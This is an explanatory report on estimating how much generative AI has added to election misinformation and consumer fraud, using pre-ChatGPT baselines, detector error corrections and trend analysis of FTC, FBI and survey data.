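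Copies saved by fact-checkers have the opposite bias. They over-represent the worst material because fact-checkers saved posts that were notorious. Researchers can use them to see what false posts looked like in 2019, but not to estimate what share of all posts was false.

### Counting campaigns

Organised campaigns leave even less for later researchers, since platforms generally delete the whole network of accounts once they find it. The surviving record is mostly the companies' own announcements. Meta, for example, said in December 2022 that it had taken down more than 200 covert networks since 2017. This figure counts only the networks Meta found, so it depends on how many investigators the company employs.

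Capture–recapture with two platforms' lists would probably give too low a total, because investigators at different companies tip each other off.

A stable count of campaigns could also hide a real change, because a campaign that produces ten times as much content as before still counts as one. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites the American intelligence agencies' judgement in September 2024 that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

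### The dispute over the 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many people expected a flood of AI fakes. Simon and Altay collected the counts that researchers, fact-checkers and platforms published afterwards.

| Where | What someone counted | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
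| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |

Simon and Altay argue that AI's influence on the results was overestimated. They rely less on these counts than on decades of research that found political messages seldom change votes, whether a person or AI writes them. They also argue that false stories spread because some people want them, and that this demand was already easy to meet.

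Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, reached a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined the 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring an actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

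That is cheap for one video, but AI can be far cheaper. The best-known fake of the campaign was a phone call to New Hampshire voters in President Biden's voice, and its maker said it took 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Saving a few hundred dollars makes no difference to a national campaign making one fake, but saving that much on each fake could matter to someone who wants a different one for each of a thousand local races. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the bottleneck is distribution, and that AI doesn't make it cheaper to reach people. This is plausible for social media, where posts compete for attention, but less so for phone calls and private messages, which reach people one at a time.

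#### What the counts could have missed

Critics object that these counts include only the AI content that somebody recognised. A reader who identified as a WIRED contributor made this point in a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's article, calling the 78 cases a tiny sample of known AI content. Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged in a note that the database might be missing many entries, though a similar German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) warns more generally that victims and organisations handle many incidents privately or never report them, so his own collection of cases gives "illustrative lower bounds".

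There is direct evidence that fact-checkers miss some AI images. Dufour's raters noticed pictures with the hallmarks of AI that the fact checks hadn't identified as such, but the study's rules didn't let them record these as AI. If fact-checkers recognised AI in 1% of the false claims they examined, and missed four AI items for every one they spotted, the true share would be 5%. For AI to account for half of the claims, they would have had to miss about 98% of it. A miss rate that high is hard to believe for the pictures and videos of 2024, but quite possible for text, which people and detection software both struggle to identify as AI-written. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how much AI-written text was in circulation.

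Private channels are another gap. The Indian study addresses this best because it sampled WhatsApp messages as well as public posts. However, it covered messages that had gone viral, so it would have missed a message tailored to one family or small group.

Some figures that seem to contradict the sceptics measure different things. Farooq and de Vreese cite research by Trauthig and colleagues, who found AI-generated election content in 80% of the 50 countries that held national elections in 2024. A single clip is enough to put a country in that 80%, so AI could still account for only 1% of the false content in each. Trauthig and colleagues also classed 69% of their cases as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan classed half of theirs as deceptive. These categories differ because content can do harm without anyone intending to deceive, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date.

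Looking only for deception may also be too narrow. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble, and use it to promote their own side as well as to attack the other. Schiff, who researches political deepfakes, said in PolitiFact's review that these deepfakes had stirred up partisan hostility and helped cement misleading impressions of candidates. An obvious cartoon can have the same effects without fooling anybody, but a count of deceptive fakes would leave it out.

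On balance, the counts are good evidence that recognisable AI fakes were a small part of the false content in the 2024 elections. They are much weaker evidence about the fakes' effects, because none of them measured how many people saw each item or what those people did next. Simon and Altay concede that much better data are needed, and claim that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

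#### Elections since 2024

Some cases from later elections are more striking. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. In the Netherlands that month, Geert Wilders apologised after journalists revealed that two of his party's members of parliament were behind a Facebook page that spread AI-generated images of a rival, Frans Timmermans. The Irish video was more serious than most of the 2024 cases because it tried to deceive people about something that could have changed the result, but single cases can't show whether AI now accounts for a larger share of false content.

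By the 2026 American midterms, part of the concern had moved to chatbots. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that millions of people now use them to find and create election information. False chatbot answers count towards the exposure rate, and their baseline for the years before ChatGPT should be close to zero. The later figure is harder to measure because the answers appear in private conversations, which fact-checkers can't see and web archives don't record. Only the companies that run the chatbots hold the logs.

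## Measuring AI's share with material dated before ChatGPT

Text is one of the few kinds of evidence for which researchers know the pre-AI state almost exactly. Hardly anyone used AI to write emails or complaints before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though OpenAI had offered access to an earlier text generator, GPT-3, since 2020. A researcher can therefore run AI-detection software on an archive of pre-ChatGPT messages and treat nearly everything it flags as a mistake.

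A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-generated. If a detector flags 12% of this year's scam emails, that result means little without the false-positive rate, because the detector might also flag 12% of the emails from 2019.

### The correction

A detector flags some texts correctly and others by mistake, so the flagged share has two parts:

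flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of recent emails, wrongly flags 3% of those sent before ChatGPT, and catches 90% of AI-written ones. The true share of AI-written emails is (12 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 10.3%. To check this, take 1,000 recent emails, of which AI wrote 103. The detector catches 93 of these and wrongly flags 27 of the other 897, so it flags 120 in total, or 12%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

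The archive supplies only the false-positive rate. To measure the detection rate, researchers ask chatbots to write messages and count how many the detector catches. This estimate is less reliable, because criminals may use different models or instructions. If the detector in the example caught only 60% of criminals' AI-written emails, the true share would be 15.8%.

Errors in the false-positive rate distort the estimate most when AI writing is rare. If the detector flags 4% of emails, a false-positive rate of 3% gives a true share of 1.1%, while a rate of 2% gives 2.3%, about twice as much. If it flags 12%, the same change raises the estimate only from 10.3% to 11.4%. The old texts should also be the same kind as the new ones, since a detector may make more mistakes on press releases than on complaints. Archives can't be used to check whether people have begun to write more like chatbots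 since 2022, which would raise the false-positive rate on recent human writing.

### Malicious email

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, applied this idea to hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. The emails from about the first ten months predate ChatGPT. The researchers ran three detectors, measured the false positives on these early emails, and also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with various language models.

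All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimated that AI had written at least 51% of spam by April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically writes to a senior employee to request a bank transfer. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the team's summary for a general audience, suggests that AI is spreading more slowly in these attacks because they depend on precision.

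These are probably underestimates. A detector that rarely flags human writing usually misses more AI writing. If it never flagged a human email and caught 80% of the AI ones, for example, a flagged share of 51% would mean a true share of 64%. The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught. The company thinks the better grammar and more formal style of AI-written emails help them get past filters. If so, AI's share of the emails that got through would be higher.

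The 51% is a share of emails, though, not of spammers. Barracuda shows two spam emails that look like rewordings of one message, and suggests that attackers send such variants to see which gets the most clicks. If one spammer used a chatbot to send 9,000 variants while nine others each wrote and sent 1,000 emails of their own, half of all the emails would be AI-generated, but only one spammer in ten would be using AI.

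### Consumer complaints

Victims and other consumers use chatbots too. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated AI's share of the text in 687,241 complaints filed with the CFPB from January 2022 onwards.

Their method estimates the AI-written share of a new batch of complaints without classifying each one. It measures how often words occur in human writing from before ChatGPT and in text from a language model, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the batch. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.6% of the sentences in this year's complaints. The AI share is then (1.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 15%. This is the same calculation as the false-positive correction, with one word as the detector. The full method combines evidence from many words, which makes the estimate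 much steadier.

The method gave an AI share of 1.5% for complaints from before ChatGPT, and Liang and colleagues treat this as its false-positive rate. The estimate began to rise sharply three or four months after ChatGPT's release, reached 15.3% by August 2023, and then rose more slowly to 17.7% by August 2024.

In tests on mixtures of old complaints and AI-written ones, the method estimated the AI-written share at 1.8% when it was really 0%, 17.1% when it was 15%, and 26.5% when it was 25%. Each estimate was about two percentage points too high. The widely quoted "roughly 18%" is not corrected for this error, and correcting it gives about 16%.

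The same tests show why the old texts must be of the same kind as the new ones. On text written entirely by humans, the method estimated an AI share of 0.9% for engineering job advertisements, 2.5% for United Nations press releases and 2.9% for those on PRNewswire. The UN's estimated AI share of 3.1% in early 2023 was therefore barely distinguishable from zero, although its later rise to 13.7% is clearly real.

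Comparisons between groups of people need more caution. By the third quarter of 2024, the estimated share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. Some detectors mistake the English of non-native speakers for AI writing, so a difference in who lives in each area could produce this gap. But the two groups had similar estimates in early 2023, so a constant difference in false positives is unlikely to explain it. Differences between small states are harder to interpret. The estimate was 29.2% for Arkansas and 2.6% for West Virginia, but in states with only a few thousand complaints, a single firm that drafts letters for its customers could have a large effect.

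#### Chatbots and the reporting rate

A chatbot can turn a few notes into a complete complaint in a minute, so some people who would once have given up may now file one. If so, AI has raised the reporting rate. Convenience probably does affect how many people file, since the FTC's simpler complaint website raised completed complaints by an estimated 28% in 2020.

The size of the effect is unknown, but it can be roughly bounded. Suppose chatbots helped to write 160 of every 1,000 complaints in 2024. If all 160 people would have complained anyway, chatbots added nothing to the count. If none would have, there would have been only 840 complaints, so chatbots raised the count by 19%. An analyst who finds that complaints grew by 50% since 2022 could report underlying growth of between 26% and 50%. This range is approximate because the method of Liang and colleagues measures a share of sentences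 rather than of complaints. It also leaves out people who learned from a chatbot that they could complain but wrote the complaint themselves.

This effect is harder to remove than the effect of a new website, which begins on a known day. AI-assisted complaints spread over several months in 2023, when AI-assisted fraud could also have been growing. If complaints rose as chatbots spread, an analyst can't tell from the timing whether more people were cheated or a larger share of victims complained. Outsiders can't extend the series much further, because the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing new complaint texts.

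### Newer models and conflicting counts

Liang and colleagues found that the rapid growth in AI's share ended in late 2023 in all the kinds of writing they studied. Perhaps most people who wanted to use a chatbot had started by then. But newer models may also be harder to detect, and the method can't reliably find AI text that someone has heavily edited. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound.

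A falling detection rate can make AI's share appear to shrink when it is growing. Suppose AI's true share rises from 20% to 30% over two years, while a detector's false-positive rate stays at 3% and its detection rate drops from 90% to 50%. The flagged share falls from 20.4% to 17.1%. An analyst who still assumes a detection rate of 90% would conclude that AI's share had fallen to 16%.

Liang and colleagues repeated their analysis of corporate press releases with training text from two versions of GPT-4 instead of the older GPT-3.5. The trends looked much the same, and the newest version, from August 2024, gave only slightly higher estimates. This suggests that newer models had not made the older detector useless by then, at least for press releases. Models have improved a great deal since, so anyone repeating the work now would need to measure the detection rate again with current ones.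 The old false-positive rate would still be usable as long as the detector had not changed.

Recent figures from security companies are hard to reconcile. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* puts AI-generated phishing at 1–4% of reported threats for most of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites a report from the training company KnowBe4 in which 82% of phishing emails involved AI.

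Some of the disagreement must come from counting different emails. Hao and colleagues studied emails that a filter had caught, whereas Hoxhunt emphasises those that got past filters. The companies may also draw the line between AI-written and AI-polished text in different places. All of these figures would be easier to interpret with a false-positive rate. Even the method of Liang and colleagues finds 1–3% AI in entirely human writing, so with a detector of similar quality, Hoxhunt's 1–4% could be all false positives, though its 56% could not. A fourteenfold rise within a month could come from one very large campaign or from a change in how the company identifies AI. Running the same detector on emails from 2021 and from November 2025 would help to tell which.

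Researchers who want a sample of human-written scams also need to check when the scams were written. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails that language models generated from people's social media posts with real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. It counted 8.6% of the real emails as personalised, compared with 75–92% of the generated ones. The paper notes that some of the real emails from 2023 onwards may also be AI-assisted. If so, the comparison is partly between AI and AI, which a sample from before ChatGPT would have avoided.

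### What victims can tell the FBI

The FBI's AI figures come from victims' complaints to IC3 rather than from detection software. In 2025, the FBI labelled 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) "AI Related". Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses (4.3%).

The label is new, so it has no baseline. In its tables for older victims, the FBI marks the 2023 and 2024 figures as "not captured" rather than as zero. The label requires only a reference to AI, so the FBI could create a baseline by searching its old complaints for such references. The result would show how often people mentioned AI in earlier years, not how often criminals used it.

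Someone might mention AI even if the criminals never used any. They may have lost money on a fake platform that advertised an "AI trading bot", or asked ChatGPT whether an offer was genuine and been told it was a scam. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, so advertising claims about AI could affect the total considerably.

Victims are also much less likely to notice AI in some crimes than in others.

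| Type of crime | All complaints, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

Phishing and business email compromise rely heavily on written messages, yet their victims mention AI least. Hao and colleagues found AI writing in 14% of business email compromise attempts, compared with the 0.5% in the table. The first figure covers attempts that a filter caught, while the second covers complaints. The crime types listed in the FBI's breakdown also account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. Even so, most of the gap probably arises because a well-written email gives its reader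 no reason to think of AI.

The FBI makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion. It notes that investment losses with a reported link to AI were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and says this gap shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the same gap would exist if most investment fraud involved no AI.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press report, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure would certainly be a floor only if criminals had used AI in every labeled case. Two invented sets of 1,000 complaints show how little we can learn from the label about the true number.

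| | AI is rare | AI is common |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in which criminals used AI | 20 | 300 |
| Share of those victims who mention it | 60% | 5% |
| Correct mentions | 12 | 15 |
| Other complaints | 980 | 700 |
| Share of those that mention AI anyway | 1% | 1% |
| Mistaken or irrelevant mentions | 10 | 7 |
| Total with the label | 22 | 22 |

Both give 2.2%, the same as the FBI's figure, although criminals used AI fifteen times as often in one as in the other.

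In principle, the false-positive correction would work for victims' labels too, but the archive doesn't contain the error rates it needs. Detection software gives the same answer to the same text in any year, so its mistakes on emails from 2021 can be used to estimate its mistakes on similar emails from 2025. But people's suspicions change with the news, and few victims in 2019 would have wondered whether a caller's voice was synthetic. Their complaints therefore can't be used to estimate how many people wrongly suspect it now. Investigators would have to check a sample of recent cases in which they could recover the recordings or the criminals' own files.

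### AI's share and AI's addition

Even a perfect measure of AI's share isn't a measure of the harm AI has added, because a chatbot may write an email that a person would otherwise have written. In this example, one in every thousand human-written scam emails succeeds.

| | Human-written emails | AI-written emails | AI's share | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 100,000 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
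| AI replaces human writing | 49,000 | 51,000 | 51% | 100 |
| AI replaces human writing and fools twice as many people | 49,000 | 51,000 | 51% | 151 |
| AI adds to human writing | 100,000 | 104,000 | 51% | 204 |

AI's share is 51% in all three later cases, but the number of victims stays the same in one, rises by half in another and slightly more than doubles in the third. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs to know the earlier numbers of emails and victims, and then test whether AI caused any increase.

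Some evidence suggests that AI-written emails are replacing human-written ones rather than adding to them. Barracuda reports that AI-written emails conveyed no more urgency than human ones, and concludes that attackers mainly use AI to refine their wording rather than change tactics. Hao said the same in a university announcement, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), but added that fewer errors could make spam more convincing and harder to detect. Attackers could also be sending more emails while using similar tactics.

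How much AI adds per email depends on whose writing it replaces. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 12% for a control group. Each group had a few dozen people at most, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between AI and the experts. If the result is right, AI saves time for a criminal who already writes like an expert but brings no extra clicks per email. Most spammers probably don't write that well, so AI could get them many more clicks.

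A low AI share can put an upper limit on the number of emails AI has added. If AI writes 14% of business email compromise attempts, people write the other 86%. Assuming people would have sent those anyway, AI has increased the number of attempts by at most 14 ÷ 86, or 16%. For spam, where AI's share is 51%, the limit is 104%. Neither limit applies to victims or losses if AI-written emails succeed more often, and both limits would be higher if the detector missed many AI-written emails.

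## Testing whether harm has risen above the baseline, and whether AI is the cause

To test whether harm has risen above the baseline, an analyst can fit a trend to the years before November 2022, project it to a later year, estimate how far the projection could miss by chance, and compare the projection with the actual figure. The projection is a rough counterfactual, or estimate of the harm to expect without AI, because it also leaves out every other change since 2022. An actual figure well above the projection shows that something increased harm but does not identify the cause.

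The obvious series to try this on is the one that news stories quote most, the losses that Americans report to the FTC.

### Reported losses from 2020 to 2025

| | Fraud reports (millions) | Investment scams ($bn) | Imposter scams ($bn) | All other fraud ($bn) | Total losses ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 2022 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
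| 2023 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| 2025 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 15.9 |

These are the totals as the FTC first published them. The first three rows come from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* for 2020, 2021 (published in 2022) and 2022 (published in 2023), and the next two from the later editions. The 2025 figures come from an FTC official's testimony to Congress in March 2026, as The Spokesman-Review reported it. The FTC gives the 2021 total as "more than $5.8 billion" in one place and $5.9 billion in another.

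Losses rose by $2.6 billion in 2021, $2.9 billion in 2022, $1.2 billion in 2023, $2.5 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. The smallest increase came in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and the largest came in 2025. The number of reports was only slightly higher in 2025 than in 2021, so most of the growth in losses since 2021 came from more money lost per report.

The official also told Congress that losses had risen by nearly 430% since 2020, and PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* repeats the figure. But $15.9 billion is only 381% more than the 2020 total of $3.3 billion. A 430% rise implies a 2020 total of about $3.0 billion, which is odd because late reports usually raise past totals.

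### Eight projections for one year

To project these losses to 2025, an analyst has to choose which years to use and what shape of trend to fit. A straight line adds the same number of dollars every year, while a constant percentage growth rate adds more dollars each year than the last.

For earlier years, the trends use $1.1 billion for 2017, $1.5 billion for 2018 and the $1.8 billion for 2019 that the FTC gave alongside its 2020 total. The FTC first reported $905 million for 2017 and $1.9 billion for 2019, then revised both. Fitting both shapes to four windows by least squares, the standard method of finding the closest trend, gives these projections for 2025.

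| Years used for the trend | Straight line | Constant percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | $3.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 2017–2022 | $12.1 billion | $30 billion |
| 2019–2022 | $15.6 billion | $46 billion |
| 2020–2022 | $17.0 billion | $40 billion |

The actual figure was $15.9 billion, far above both projections based on the years before the pandemic and far below every constant-percentage projection that includes the pandemic years. Compared with straight-line projections, it is above the trend from 2017–2022, almost exactly on the trend from 2019–2022, and below the trend from 2020–2022. Correct arithmetic can therefore show either that fraud has risen sharply since ChatGPT or that it has slowed down, depending on the years and type of trend chosen.

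The 2017–2019 trends are little help in judging AI's effect, because losses had already risen well above them before ChatGPT. Losses in 2022 were $8.8 billion, against projections of $2.9 billion and $3.8 billion. The constant-percentage growth projection from 2017–2019 also depends heavily on which totals are used. With the first-published totals, it would give about $18 billion for 2025 instead of $8.1 billion, though losses in 2022 would still be well above its path. The straight line through 2017–2022 fits badly and puts losses in 2017 slightly below zero. The constant growth rate for the same years is 54%, which would take losses past $600 billion a year by 2032. Growth that fast has to slow down at some point, so a slowdown after 2022 isn't evidence that AI had no effect.

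The most cautious reading is that losses kept rising by about the same dollar amount each year as before. They rose by an average of $2.75 billion a year from 2020 to 2022 and $2.95 billion a year from 2023 to 2025. The annual growth rate fell from about 63% to 26%.

#### How wide the margins are

A projection needs a margin of error, and for a straight line the usual formula is:

margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/D)

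Here s measures the typical distance of the yearly figures from the line, and n is the number of years used. The term d is the distance from the middle of those years to the projected year, so the margin grows as the projection reaches further ahead. D is the sum of the squared distances of the years from that middle. The multiplier t depends on n, and for a 95% margin it is about 2.8 with six years and 12.7 with three.

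For 2017–2022, s is $1.20 billion, d is 5.5 and D is 17.5. The square root is 1.70, so the margin is 2.78 × 1.20 × 1.70, or $5.7 billion. The projection of $12.1 billion therefore has a range of $6.4 billion to $17.8 billion. The same calculation on the logarithms of the losses gives a range of $15 billion to $61 billion for the projection that assumes constant percentage growth. The actual $15.9 billion is inside both ranges, near the top of the first and the bottom of the second, so neither test shows a departure from the trend.

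Using only the 2020–2022 data, the straight line gives a range of about $12 billion to $22 billion for 2025. Constant percentage growth gives about $2 billion to $700 billion, so any conceivable figure for 2025 would fall within the range. Even these ranges are too narrow if the assumed growth pattern is wrong, or if one unusually bad year tends to follow another, which is probably the case when the same gangs are still operating.

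#### Inflation, revisions and new contributors

American consumer prices rose by about 24% between 2020 and 2025, so inflation accounts for part of the increase in reported losses. Losses in 2025 were 4.8 times as high as in 2020, or 3.9 times as high after adjusting for inflation. The adjustment also raises the 2019–2022 figures used to fit the trend, which increases the straight-line projection for 2025 from $15.6 billion to $17.1 billion. Reported losses in 2025 were close to the unadjusted projection but below the adjusted one.

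The FTC also revises its totals as late reports come in. The 2021 total, first published as $5.9 billion, had become $6.1 billion a year later, according to Fox Business' *Consumers reported losing nearly $8.8 billion to scams in 2022*. In June 2026 the FTC put the increase from 2024 to 2025 at about 25%. The first-published totals give 27%, so the 2024 figure must have grown to about $12.7 billion by then. These two revisions are small compared with the margins above, but both raised the total, so comparing a revised 2022 total with a first-published 2025 total would understate the rise. The table of yearly losses avoids this by using first-published figures for every year from 2020 onwards.

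Changes in recording are a bigger worry. In 2020 IC3 began sending complaints to Consumer Sentinel, and that October the FTC launched a redesigned reporting website, which brought in more complaints. Both changes would make reported losses climb faster than actual losses between 2019 and 2021. The projected trend would then be too steep, and a real rise after 2022 could go undetected. The dozens of data sources added in 2025 would have the opposite effect, making losses more likely to exceed the trend even without a real rise. Nobody outside the FTC can measure either effect on the dollar totals, because the FTC doesn't publish losses by contributor.

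### A survey, and two countries where losses fell

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is a useful check because it doesn't depend on victims' willingness to contact the police. The ONS estimated 3.4 million frauds for the year to March 2017 and 3.7 million for the year to March 2020. Phone interviews during the pandemic gave a higher figure, 4.5 million for the year to March 2022. After home visits resumed, the estimate was 3.5 million for the year to March 2023 and 3.2 million for the year to March 2024. It then rose 31% to 4.2 million for the year to March 2025.

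Survey respondents report on the previous 12 months, so the estimate for the year to March 2024 mostly covers the period after ChatGPT's release, and it is among the lowest in the series. The later estimate of 4.2 million is the highest from home interviews. If AI caused the rise between the two estimates, it did so after a delay of more than a year. That is possible, because criminals needed time to adopt the tools and the tools were improving. But the rise looks larger because it starts from an unusually low year. The 4.2 million is only about 14% above the level in the year to March 2020. It is also below the phone estimate from before ChatGPT, although the change of method makes that comparison unreliable.

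Reported losses have fallen in some places where criminals had the same AI tools as elsewhere. Australia's official total, which combines reports to Scamwatch with those to banks and other bodies, fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. In Britain, UK Finance's figure for losses to bank-transfer scams fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024.

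The arrival of generative AI has not made reported losses rise everywhere, but it may still have made them higher than they would otherwise have been. Australia opened a national anti-scam centre in 2023, and British banks were adding checks and refunding more victims. Those measures might have cut losses further without AI, so even where losses fell, testing for AI's effect requires an estimate of what they would have been without it.

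### What else changed

At least five other developments could explain the growth in American losses. The FTC's figures on how criminals reached victims and how victims paid give some idea of the timing.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Growth 2020–22 | Growth 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses that began on social media | $257m | $1,228m | $1,858m | ×4.8 | ×1.5 |
| Losses that began with a phone call | $436m | $798m | $948m | ×1.8 | ×1.2 |
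| Losses that began with an email | $247m | $413m | $502m | ×1.7 | ×1.2 |
| Losses paid by bank transfer | $314m | $1,587m | $2,089m | ×5.1 | ×1.3 |
| Reports of losses over $10,000 | 39,734 | 86,219 | 124,708 | ×2.2 | ×1.4 |
| All fraud losses | $3,305m | $8,767m | $12,537m | ×2.7 | ×1.4 |

The figures in every row grew much faster before ChatGPT's release than after. They are incomplete, because around 40% of reports omit how the criminal made contact and over 80% omit how the victim paid.

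Pandemic lockdowns moved shopping, work and courtship online. Fortune (2026) dates the surge in social media scams to this period and gives losses of $134 million for 2019, then a record. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at $2.1 billion, about eight times the 2020 figure. More than half of that increase had happened by 2022. The pandemic makes the later years hard to judge. If it permanently moved people to places where scammers could reach them, that is enough to explain the continued growth. If its effect was temporary, losses should have fallen afterwards, so something else must have kept them rising.

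Cryptocurrency lets a victim send a large sum abroad in minutes, with no bank to reverse the payment. In the FTC's data, losses paid in cryptocurrency nearly doubled from $750 million in 2021 to $1.43 billion in 2022, then stayed at about $1.4 billion in 2023 and 2024. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) notes that cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI's IC3 in 2025, over half the total. That was 22% more than in 2024, but total IC3 losses rose by about 26%, so cryptocurrency's share fell slightly. Cryptocurrency is therefore a strong explanation for the level of losses and their growth up to 2022, but a weaker one for the latest acceleration.

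**Instant payments.** A bank transfer that arrives in seconds leaves the victim no time to reconsider. The Federal Reserve opened its own instant payment service, FedNow, in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, so an analyst with yearly data could easily confuse their effects. The FTC's "bank transfer or payment" category doesn't separate instant transfers from slower ones, so the contribution of instant transfers is unknown.

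Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run scam compounds, guarded sites where they force trafficked people to befriend strangers online and talk them into fake investments. These compounds spread during and after the pandemic. Investment scams, their main business, account for $4.1 billion of the $7.1 billion rise in annual losses between 2022 and 2025. The spread of compounds and the use of AI can overlap as explanations for this rise. When a compound gives its workers a chatbot to write and translate their messages, the losses depend on the combination of the two.

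The FTC official said the growth was "largely driven" by more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. That describes where the growth occurred but doesn't explain its cause. Older people with more savings, long investment scams, easier ways to send money and convincing fake videos could all produce larger losses. The median loss in investment scams rose from $1,566 in 2020 to $5,000 in 2022 and $9,196 in 2024, so the trend towards larger losses was well under way before ChatGPT was released.

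A change in reporting could add to all five. Consumer advocates told The Spokesman-Review that people have become more willing to report losing money.

### Designs that could separate AI from the rest

#### A break in the trend

An interrupted time series tests whether a trend changed at a particular date. It extends the level-shift model, which finds a jump caused by a new recording system, by allowing the slope to change too:

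log Y(t) = a + bt + cS(t) + d(t − T)S(t) + error

Y(t) is the loss in month t, T is the month of ChatGPT's release, and S(t) is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. b is the underlying growth, c is any sudden jump at T, and d is any change in growth after T. AI spread gradually, so any effect it had would be more likely to appear in d than in c.

The method needs many observations on each side, but the data books contain only three yearly totals before ChatGPT and three after. Monthly figures would improve precision, but they wouldn't fix the main weakness, which is that d includes the effect of everything that changed growth after November 2022, including FedNow and the compounds. It would be better to replace the date with a measure of AI use, such as the rising share of AI-written spam that Hao and colleagues found, but anything else that rose steadily over the same months would fit equally well.

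#### Scams that AI helped more, and less

A stronger design compares two kinds of fraud that went through the same years. If AI helped one much more than the other, the first should have pulled ahead after 2022. Economists call this difference-in-differences. For growth rates, the calculation is a ratio of ratios:

relative effect = (later ÷ earlier, exposed scam) ÷ (later ÷ earlier, comparison scam)

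Imposter scams seem a natural choice for the exposed group, because cloned voices and fluent messages should make it easier to pose as a relative or a bank. Losses to them rose 31%, from $2.67 billion in 2022 to $3.5 billion in 2025, while losses to all other fraud rose 103%, from $6.1 billion to $12.4 billion. The relative effect is 1.31 ÷ 2.03, or 0.65, which, taken literally, would mean that AI reduced losses to imposter scams by about a third.

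That conclusion is implausible. The method assumes that imposter scams and other fraud would have grown in parallel without AI, but imposter scams were already falling behind before 2022. Relative to other fraud, they fell by about 12% a year between 2020 and 2022 and about 14% a year between 2022 and 2025. Because the gap widened at nearly the same pace in both periods, this comparison shows no sign of an AI effect on imposter scams in either direction.

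A longer baseline gives a similar answer. Kiplinger's *Scams Cost Consumers $8.8 Billion in 2022* lists the losses to imposter scams reported to the FTC from 2018 to 2022, starting at $492 million. A straight line through those five years projects $4.5 billion for 2025, a billion more than people reported. These losses have nearly tripled since 2020, as the FTC states, but they had already more than doubled by 2022.

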